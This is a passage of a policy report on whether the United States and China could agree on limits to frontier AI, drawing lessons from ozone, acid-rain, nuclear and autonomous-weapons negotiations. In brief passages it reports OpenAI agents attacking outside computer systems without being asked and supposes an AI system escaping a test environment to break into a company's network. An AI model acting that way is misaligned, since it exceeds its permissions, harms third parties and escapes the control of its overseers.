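The ban treaty's first review conference, by contrast, ended on December 4 with a declaration that calls nuclear deterrence a "fallacy," according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the members also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but did not agree on how to fund that help in the long term.

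The members could agree on strong language because no laggard took part. None of them has nuclear warheads, so their agreement did not remove any. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually discredit nuclear weapons, as the earlier ban did to some extent with landmines. There is little sign of this yet, and in the declaration the members express alarm at the growing reliance on nuclear deterrence.

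A ban on frontier AI without the United States and China would have the same problem as long as those two countries had the most capable systems. It might still help other countries protect themselves, for instance by keeping dangerous systems out of their markets, but it would not directly slow the two leaders.

### Trade limits in the ozone treaty

Keen governments are more likely to win over a pivotal laggard if they can change what it gains by joining or loses by refusing. The Montreal Protocol did both, with a fund for developing countries and trade rules that penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. From 1993 they also restricted imports of non-members' refrigerators, air conditioners and other listed products containing CFCs.

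The penalty for staying out grew as more countries joined. Suppose a country would lose $30 million a year by giving up CFCs and earns $100 million a year from exporting refrigerators.

| Share of its export market that has joined | Annual loss if it stays out | Annual loss if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | $30 million |
| 30% | $30 million | $30 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $30 million |

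The country joins once members make up more than 30 percent of its market. Its joining raises the cost of staying outside for the remaining countries, so a few early members can eventually bring in many others. For most exporters, members' share of the market was well above 30 percent from the start, because the protocol could not take effect until states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

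The rules also allowed trade with a non-member that could show it was complying anyway, so the restrictions targeted a country's use of CFCs rather than its refusal to sign. South Korea joined in 1992, and a major reason was probably concern for its exports of refrigerators and cars with air conditioning. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009.

The effect of the trade rules is hard to separate from that of the money and the falling price of substitutes. The rules probably mattered less for China and India, whose manufacturers sold mostly at home, than for smaller exporters. That may be why the other members also had to pay those two countries, which the treaty's success depended heavily on.

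A trade penalty works only if the members are willing to impose it. In the ozone case they had a commercial reason to, because the ban kept production from moving to non-members. Other trade penalties may hurt the countries that impose them. Hovi and colleagues report that the economist Scott Barrett dismissed trade measures on climate for this reason. They also cite a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which carbon pricing combined with import tariffs led to high participation and large cuts in emissions.

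Members also need to control something the laggard wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. Trade pressure on China over AI would have to meet the same condition. If only the two rivals took part, only one government could penalize a refusal, so the penalties for refusing could not grow as others joined.

### Britain and the large power plants

Other members of the European Community got Britain to accept cuts in sulphur dioxide emissions without penalizing it directly. In 1983 the European Commission proposed that member states cut emissions from large combustion plants by 60 percent from 1980 levels by 1995. The decision required unanimity, so Britain could block it, and some poorer members also objected. Hovi and Sprinz report that Britain gave way after the others compensated its fellow objectors and left it isolated.

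The 1988 directive set a different limit for each country. The limits for existing plants suggest that lighter obligations were at least part of the compensation.

| Country | Change from 1980 by 1993 | By 1998 | By 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, France, Belgium, Netherlands | −40% | −60% | −70% |
| Britain | −20% | −40% | −60% |
| Spain | 0% | −24% | −37% |
| Greece | +6% | +6% | +6% |
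| Ireland | +25% | +25% | +25% |
| Portugal | +102% | +135% | +79% |

Britain accepted the 60 percent cut, but with a deadline eight years later than the Commission had proposed. To get Britain's consent, the keener governments had to accept this delay and large increases in Portugal and Ireland.

Britain was pivotal because its veto would have blocked the directive. Isolation worked because Britain had to keep dealing with the same governments on many other subjects. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the effect of isolation depends largely on whether the isolated government is willing to hold out. British policy was also changing for other reasons. In 1986, two years before the agreement, the government approved equipment to remove sulphur at some of its power stations.

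In an agreement between the United States and China, the nearest equivalent to Britain's partners would be companies, officials and legislators inside the reluctant country. The other government might compensate some of them, for example by opening its market to companies that would lose sales under an AI limit. But an open attempt to split a rival's domestic coalition could easily backfire.

### Promises that do not bind

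A government that expects to cut a pollutant by 20 to 40 percent can safely accept a binding target of no more than 20 percent. If the target is not binding, it may aim for 40 percent, and even if it falls short at 30, that is still better than 20. Victor calls such targets "stretch" goals.

In 1988, European governments adopted the binding Sofia Protocol, which only froze nitrogen oxide emissions. On the same occasion, 12 of the countries also made a non-binding declaration that they would cut theirs by about 30 percent by 1998. They could make this much more ambitious promise without waiting for the laggards, but several of them, including Norway, missed the target.

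The North Sea states had set similar goals at a conference in London in 1987, where their ministers promised to roughly halve the nutrients and dangerous substances reaching vulnerable parts of the sea between 1985 and 1995. Ministers met again every few years to review progress. According to Victor, these reviews forced governments to explain any shortfalls. Most of these states halved their phosphorus discharges, which came largely from sewage and detergents. They cut nitrogen by only about a quarter, since much of it came from farms and was harder to control.

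Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared binding and non-binding agreements on the North Sea, air pollution and fisheries subsidies. They confirmed that governments adopt ambitious goals more easily when the goals are not binding. The main reason was that non-binding agreements are more flexible, not that they avoid ratification or raise less concern about compliance costs.

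Ambitious goals may still have less effect than enforceable rules. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compares the Sofia Protocol, which was legally binding but hard to enforce, with a European Union directive on the same emissions. The directive reduced emissions more, probably because the European Union could enforce its rules, and it accounts for much of the protocol's apparent success. This casts doubt on Isaksen's estimate of the protocol's effect and suggests that some non-binding goals may also have owed their success to binding laws in force at the same time.

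The keener states could make these promises alone, so they did not need the laggards' agreement. The promises worked best where governments reviewed each other's progress and had other reasons to act. A state that missed its target also did its neighbors limited harm. If Norway discharged too much nitrogen, for example, Denmark had slightly dirtier water. The harm could be more serious in an AI race, because one side might fall behind for good if the other missed a target for restraint.

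Reviewing progress would also be harder between rivals. Victor thinks costlier climate promises will need verification, but that consensus on a serious review mechanism is "all but impossible." Victor proposes that some countries volunteer for close review first. In an AI race, a volunteer would risk exposing its secrets.

Rivals have nevertheless kept some non-binding promises. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Without a treaty or inspections, the two governments withdrew thousands of weapons from service. The United States later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

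Both sides had their own reasons to give up these weapons. The Cold War was ending, and both feared that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its arsenal. Similar announcements on AI would be most credible for systems that each government already considered too dangerous or not useful enough to develop, and much less credible for systems that either government expected would give it a lasting lead.

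## What governments have so far agreed on AI

No agreement between the United States and China limits how capable their AI systems may become or how quickly developers may release them. Both governments have accepted weaker texts on AI, and the talks behind those texts offer some evidence about Underdal's law. That evidence is better where keen governments proposed something stronger and a reluctant one rejected it. A weak text alone does not support the law, since perhaps no government wanted a stronger one.

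### Private companies and the Council of Europe

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires governments to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the talks, but China did not.

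The main dispute was over private companies. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted companies to have the same obligations as public bodies. The United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to include companies, and Britain, Canada and Japan were sympathetic. Under the final text, every party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also "address" the risks from other companies, either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures," and declare which it has chosen.

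The United States accepted somewhat more than it had wanted, because no party may ignore private companies altogether. How much more is unclear, since a government could declare that its existing laws were appropriate measures. The choice works like the differentiated obligations in environmental treaties. American reluctance reduced what the United States would have to do, but the EU could still apply the full obligations to companies in Europe, which its own AI Act, which became law the same year, already regulated.

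The Council's members could have adopted a stricter treaty without the United States. They probably made the concession because the United States has most of the leading AI companies, which made it pivotal in practice. The United States signed the treaty in September 2024 but has not ratified it. Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol likewise accepted emissions trading, largely at American insistence, and the United States then stayed out.

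The treaty exempts national security activities and excludes national defense, so it does not cover the uses of AI over which the United States and China compete most directly.

### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park, the British government hosted the first in a series of international AI summits. The participants acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. They also accepted that countries might regulate AI differently.

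| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who did not | What they endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major participant | Joint study of the risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China | Work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe |
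| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | No major power | Voluntary cooperation on access to AI, skills and trustworthy systems |

None of these texts is binding, and none limits what a government may build. At the New Delhi summit, an American official, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, which suggests that the declaration required little.

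The pattern roughly fits the law. The United States and China both endorsed the general texts at Bletchley and New Delhi, but China did not join the Seoul text on thresholds for severe risk. Paris fits less well, because the United States and Britain rejected a statement that was no more demanding than the others. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned there that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. The law does not explain why a government would reject a text partly for being too weak, since a state that wants stronger measures can usually accept a weak agreement and do more by itself.

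The summits are also a poor test because no country held a veto. If one refused to sign, the host could still publish the declaration with the other countries' signatures.

The most specific promise of restraint at these summits came from companies. At Seoul, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and no government enforces the promise.

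### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The best evidence comes from talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. The same forum failed to ban landmines in 1996. In November 2026 its parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

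Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to move toward them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that by the middle of the Geneva conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

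The main opponents were Russia, the United States and Israel. Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. It had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the week. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the account gives the wording at each stage.

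| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate," and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol," mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions |
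| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

A clear majority of states backed the opening proposal, and about a dozen wanted to finish within one year instead of two. The majority then gave up one element after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. At two in the morning, Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by half past three. Delegates told each other that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. A negotiator who can credibly say this has a strong position, because arguments made in the room can't change those instructions.

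The group of experts now has until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument. The members will then decide, again by consensus, whether it should be binding, so Russia or the United States can still block a treaty.

If the convention had used a two-thirds rule, 86 votes would have been enough even with all 128 parties voting. The 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement might well have won, although some that were only open to one might have voted differently if the vote had counted. Like Underdal, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) links the consensus rule to a weak outcome, saying the rule made a "low common denominator" likely.

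The result was still a small advance on earlier decisions. In 2021 the members told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures," according to the UN (2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature," wording that the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls carefully crafted. In 2026 they asked for the instrument itself. Russia and the United States therefore accepted more than a repeat of the old mandate, and the United States also accepted a much shorter timetable than the five years it had proposed.

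The experts' mandate ran only until the 2026 conference. If the members had agreed on nothing, the states that wanted a treaty could have negotiated one elsewhere without the opponents, as happened with landmines. That possibility may explain why Russia and the United States agreed to talks at all, since they probably preferred a slow process with a veto to a faster one without it. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) complained of the obstacles that the military powers had imposed, but took comfort that a protocol "remains a possibility."

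In a bilateral negotiation on frontier AI, the government that wants a stronger agreement could not use the threat of a treaty with other countries as leverage, since that treaty would leave out its main rival.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries took up AI again in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before Xi's visit to Washington. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The Chinese commerce ministry called an exchange in that round of talks the first dialogue on AI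 within the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

The leaders' summit produced two commitments, both announced in the White House fact sheet. The first is a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The second is a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems that surpass humans.

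The Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contains the same two commitments but uses the ordinary term "AI." According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House had said both sides agreed to use Trump's term. A separate Chinese account of the leaders' meeting adds that AI "must be kept under human control."

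Berkowitz points out that neither government had explained what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report. A government could therefore keep its promise and still report almost nothing. For example, if an American system escaped from a test environment and broke into a Chinese company's network, the published agreement would not clearly require Washington to tell Beijing.

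Lonergan concludes that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control and would not restrain either country's AI development. They have no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that helped rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. Such measures can be valuable without limiting weapons.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) has the fullest version of his remarks. Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that the understanding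 had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

The reported understanding between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI is the closest the United States and China have come to matched restraint on AI, since both would accept the same limit on how they use it. But the account comes from one side, and neither government appears to have published a joint text. The word "major" could exempt a drone that chooses its own target in a small engagement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

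The pledge is probably also shallow, as Downs and colleagues use the word. Neither government had announced any wish to let AI start a major military operation, so both could comply without changing their plans. The pledge could begin to constrain them if commanders came to believe that human decisions were too slow.

As of early December, neither government appears to have published results from a November session of the dialogue. It is unclear whether officials met separately or the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen replaced the session.

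It is hard to tell which government was the laggard in these agreements. The United States proposed an incident mechanism and got one, at least in outline. Neither side is known to have asked for a cap on training, a delay before release or inspections. If neither wanted any of these, the agreements would look just as they do now, and no laggard would have weakened them. The bilateral record is therefore consistent with Underdal's law but hardly tests it.

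The talks also took place alongside trade negotiations, and the same official led the American side in both. At the September summit, the leaders extended a trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This overlap would make it easy to exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, a kind of deal that Underdal's law leaves out, but nothing published so far shows that the two governments have made one.

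### Votes at the United Nations

Governments have also made decisions on AI over American opposition. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States objected and forced a vote. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting alongside it.

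A vote in November 2026 was much closer. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected to it. Russia wrote the draft, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The resolution supports the scientific panel and the global dialogue, affirms the UN's role in discussing AI and leaves out military uses. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

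The disagreement was largely about the UN's role, so it does not show a keen majority defeating a laggard. The EU, which has some of the world's strictest AI rules, voiced objections, while Russia, which had just resisted the word "negotiate" in Geneva, sponsored the text. This also illustrates Underdal's point that the least enthusiastic party can differ from one measure to another.

Autonomous weapons allow a better comparison, because governments considered them under two decision rules within weeks of each other. In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A month later, the consensus rule in Geneva prevented a much smaller group from agreeing even to "negotiate." The comparison is not exact, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations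 and a government risks little by voting for one, whereas the Geneva decision could have led to a binding treaty.

Majority voting at the UN keeps a reluctant power from controlling the text of a resolution, but that power can ignore the resolution once it passes. If the United States or China voted against a resolution asking for limits on frontier AI, it could do the same.

### Whether the subject is simply too new

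Early agreements on AI might be undemanding simply because governments do not yet know what to limit. Treaties on other subjects often began this way. The 1979 convention on air pollution set no limits on emissions until the Helsinki Protocol added the first ones six years later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer also set no limits, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. If so, AI agreements should become more demanding as governments learn more, even if the same countries remain the most reluctant.

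The slow progress in Geneva from "possible measures" to "an instrument" gives this explanation some support. But the explanation cannot account for the conference's last two days, when the text lost its binding form, its prohibitions and the word "negotiate" even though nobody had learned anything important about autonomous weapons in that time. Objections from Russia and the United States explain those losses much better.

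A new subject can still produce a strong agreement. In 1995 the members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons had spread. Any member could have vetoed the ban, as now, but the United States had dropped its opposition shortly before. The decision was also easier, because blinding lasers are a narrow category that armies could do without. Autonomy, by contrast, is a feature of many weapons, and Russia is fighting a war in which drones are central.

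Newness is a more convincing explanation for the narrow scope of the bilateral agreements. Two governments that cannot yet define an AI incident are unlikely to agree on a limit on the size of training runs. Their understandings have also widened a little in two years, from decisions about nuclear weapons to major military actions in general.

The final Geneva text fits the law well, although it went further than either Russia or the United States had wanted. The Council of Europe treaty fits only partly, because European governments could accept heavier obligations for themselves. Both results are compatible with the floor and count only against the cruder claim that the least ambitious government simply gets what it wants.

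A case would count as evidence against the law only if a pivotal government stated its limit beforehand and then accepted a stricter one without compensation, outside pressure or a change in its interests. None of these AI negotiations clearly qualifies. Even Washington's acceptance of a two-year timetable does not, because the United States never said it would refuse anything shorter than five years, and the risk of a treaty made elsewhere put some pressure on it to compromise.

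## Whether the United States or China would be the laggard

The two governments' statements and interests suggest that which of them would be the laggard on frontier AI depends on the kind of restraint. This evidence is a better guide than the talks so far, which do not show who the laggard would be. The table gives a judgment on each kind of restraint, assuming that both governments keep their positions of late 2026.

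| Kind of restraint | Likelier laggard | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower pace of development | United States | Moderate | Its president has publicly refused to slow down |
| Equal, low ceiling on computing | United States | High | The ceiling would restrict American companies first |
| Freeze on computing at current levels | China | High | The freeze would preserve a large American lead |
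| Limits on releasing open-weight models | China | Moderate | Chinese companies rely on such releases more |
| Binding limits on military use | United States | Low | It has opposed a treaty, but China's own proposal is narrow |
| Intrusive inspection | China | Low | It has long resisted inspection, but Washington has secrets to protect too |

### What Washington has said about slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, so progress could outpace efforts to control it. A group of OpenAI's agents had also attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with him.

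President Trump responded the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on "negative forces." He wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins." *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge.

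These are arguments against slowing down unilaterally. Matching limits on both countries would at least partly answer them, since neither country would fall behind by complying. But Trump also rejected closer cooperation after his September summit with Xi Jinping. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." An American official had already rejected global governance of AI outright at the New Delhi summit in February.

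The administration has instead asked companies to regulate themselves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding." Amodei signed it but called it only "a start."

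### Companies, Congress and the states

Support for a slower pace is wider in the United States than the president's statements suggest. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, lists leaders at Google among supporters of a coordinated slowdown.

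Some of these supporters want a slowdown that keeps China behind. Amodei argued in September that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while keeping its chip export controls. Anthropic says in a policy paper that the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid squandering their advantage.

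Chinese experts Qi interviewed for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, said that American advocates and opponents of a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. That is unfair to people who fear losing control of AI, but it points to a real difficulty. A US government that adopted Amodei's position would be more eager to slow down than Trump's government, but it might still offer terms that Beijing would refuse.

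Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. Reason (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. Garekar describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and expects no significant safety law before a major incident.

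States have gone further than Congress, though not toward a slower pace:

- **California.** Since January 2026, a state law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days.
- **New York.** From January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.
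- **Illinois.** A law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws caps computing power or sets a waiting period. They could still make a later agreement easier to carry out, because companies would already have auditors and reporting systems. But the federal government may oppose even these requirements, since in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of light regulation.

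### What Beijing has said

China's first official response to the American calls for a slowdown was unfriendly. On September 14, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese service published slightly milder wording, in which Guo objects to spreading various "threat narratives."

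Guo gave a fuller answer the next day. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he called on governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI from getting out of control. He also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. On September 28, Guo said that China was ready to keep talking to Washington through the two governments' dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese service.

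China's published plans call for both safety and rapid growth. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports international safety standards but proposes no limit on capability. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for adoption of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Chinese authorities published a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026, with an updated classification of risks and recommended countermeasures.

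China's binding rules mostly concern what companies offer to the public. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A company could therefore train a very powerful system without triggering these rules if it used the system only internally, which is where AI that builds better AI would first matter.

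The heads of Chinese laboratories have shown more interest in obtaining chips than in slowing down. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called artificial superintelligence the industry's ultimate goal. Some researchers are more worried. In November 2025 Chen Deli of DeepSeek warned that AI could eventually take over most human work and said technology companies should help protect society.

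Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, promising to test their models and set up safety teams. No head of a leading Chinese laboratory appears to have joined the American executives' call for a slower pace, although Chinese executives have less freedom to contradict their government's policy.

The United States is more likely to be the laggard on slowing AI development, because its president has refused to slow down and China's government has not. This conclusion deserves only moderate confidence, since China has made no offer that the United States could have accepted, and its growth plans suggest that it would not find a slowdown easy either.

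### Public opinion

American voters seem more willing to slow down than their government is. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. But 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A politician could therefore cite the survey for or against a slowdown that let China catch up.

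The Chinese public appears more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese sample was an online panel, more urban and educated than the general population.

In a smaller survey in 2023, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a research group in Beijing, asked 566 people in China about an open letter that proposed a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. About 27 percent supported the pause, while more than 90 percent supported an ethics and safety framework for large models. The respondents were not a representative sample, and the models of 2023 were far weaker than today's.

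None of these surveys measured whether people would accept a limit that also bound the other country. They suggest that public pressure is more likely to influence the US government than the Chinese government, because American voters are more worried and can replace their government.

### How large the American lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026. Such estimates compare only released models, so they miss any stronger systems that companies in either country have not released.

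The gap in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (2026) compared one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has about 7 percent of the American site's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

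Two sites are too few to represent the two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covered more sites and found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it recorded, and China about 15 percent. The ratio was about five to one, compared with about fourteen to one between the two sites. But the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total and are now well over a year old.

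Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that recent smuggling cases suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. Estimates that count only known Chinese clusters may therefore be too low.

### Freezes and ceilings

Differences in AI capability support two opposite predictions about the laggard: that it would be the leader, which has the most to lose by slowing down, or the follower, which would not accept an agreement that keeps it second. Either can be right, because a limit can preserve the leader's advantage or let the follower catch up.

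Suppose China is seven months behind the United States. If both countries paused all development for a year, China would still be seven months behind at the end. If they instead agreed to cap capabilities at the level of today's best American system, China could keep working and catch up in about seven months. China would therefore prefer the cap, and the United States would prefer the pause.

Limits on computing have the same effect. In Epoch AI's comparison, the Chinese site has 7% of the American site's capacity.

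| Rule | American site | Chinese site | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current size | 100 | 7 | China would stay far behind |
| Equal ceiling of 50 | 50 | Up to 50 | The United States would lose half its capacity and all of its lead |
| Equal ceiling of 200 | Up to 200 | Up to 200 | Few at first, because the ceiling restricts neither side yet |
| Chinese ceiling at half the American one | 100 | Up to 50 | China could grow sevenfold but would have to accept second place |

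An equal ceiling may also produce unequal results. Liang said that American chip restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. If that were still true, a Chinese developer with a capacity of 50 could do only what an American developer could do with 12.5 to 25, and Beijing could reasonably argue that an equal ceiling left it behind.

The United States already restricts China's access to computing power without an agreement. In early 2026 it loosened its export controls on chips just below its most advanced, but license applicants must certify that total shipments to China will not exceed 50 percent of equivalent shipments to American users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). This condition resembles the last row of the table, except that China never agreed to it.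 Since Washington can preserve part of its lead this way, it has less reason to accept restrictions on its own companies in exchange for restrictions on Chinese ones.

Beijing's language suggests that it would want equal terms. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to build a relationship "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity," according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). In its Japanese account of Guo's later remarks, Xinhua translates "reciprocity" with a word meaning "on an equal footing." But the phrase covers the whole relationship, so it is only weak evidence about computing limits.

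A follower is also more likely to accept a freeze if it expects to fall further behind without one, as Japan did before the Washington Naval Treaty. China's government might reason the same way if it believed American AI systems were about to speed up the research behind their own successors. A seven-month gap could then grow quickly, and a freeze would look less unfair. But Washington would be less willing to stop if it believed the same thing.

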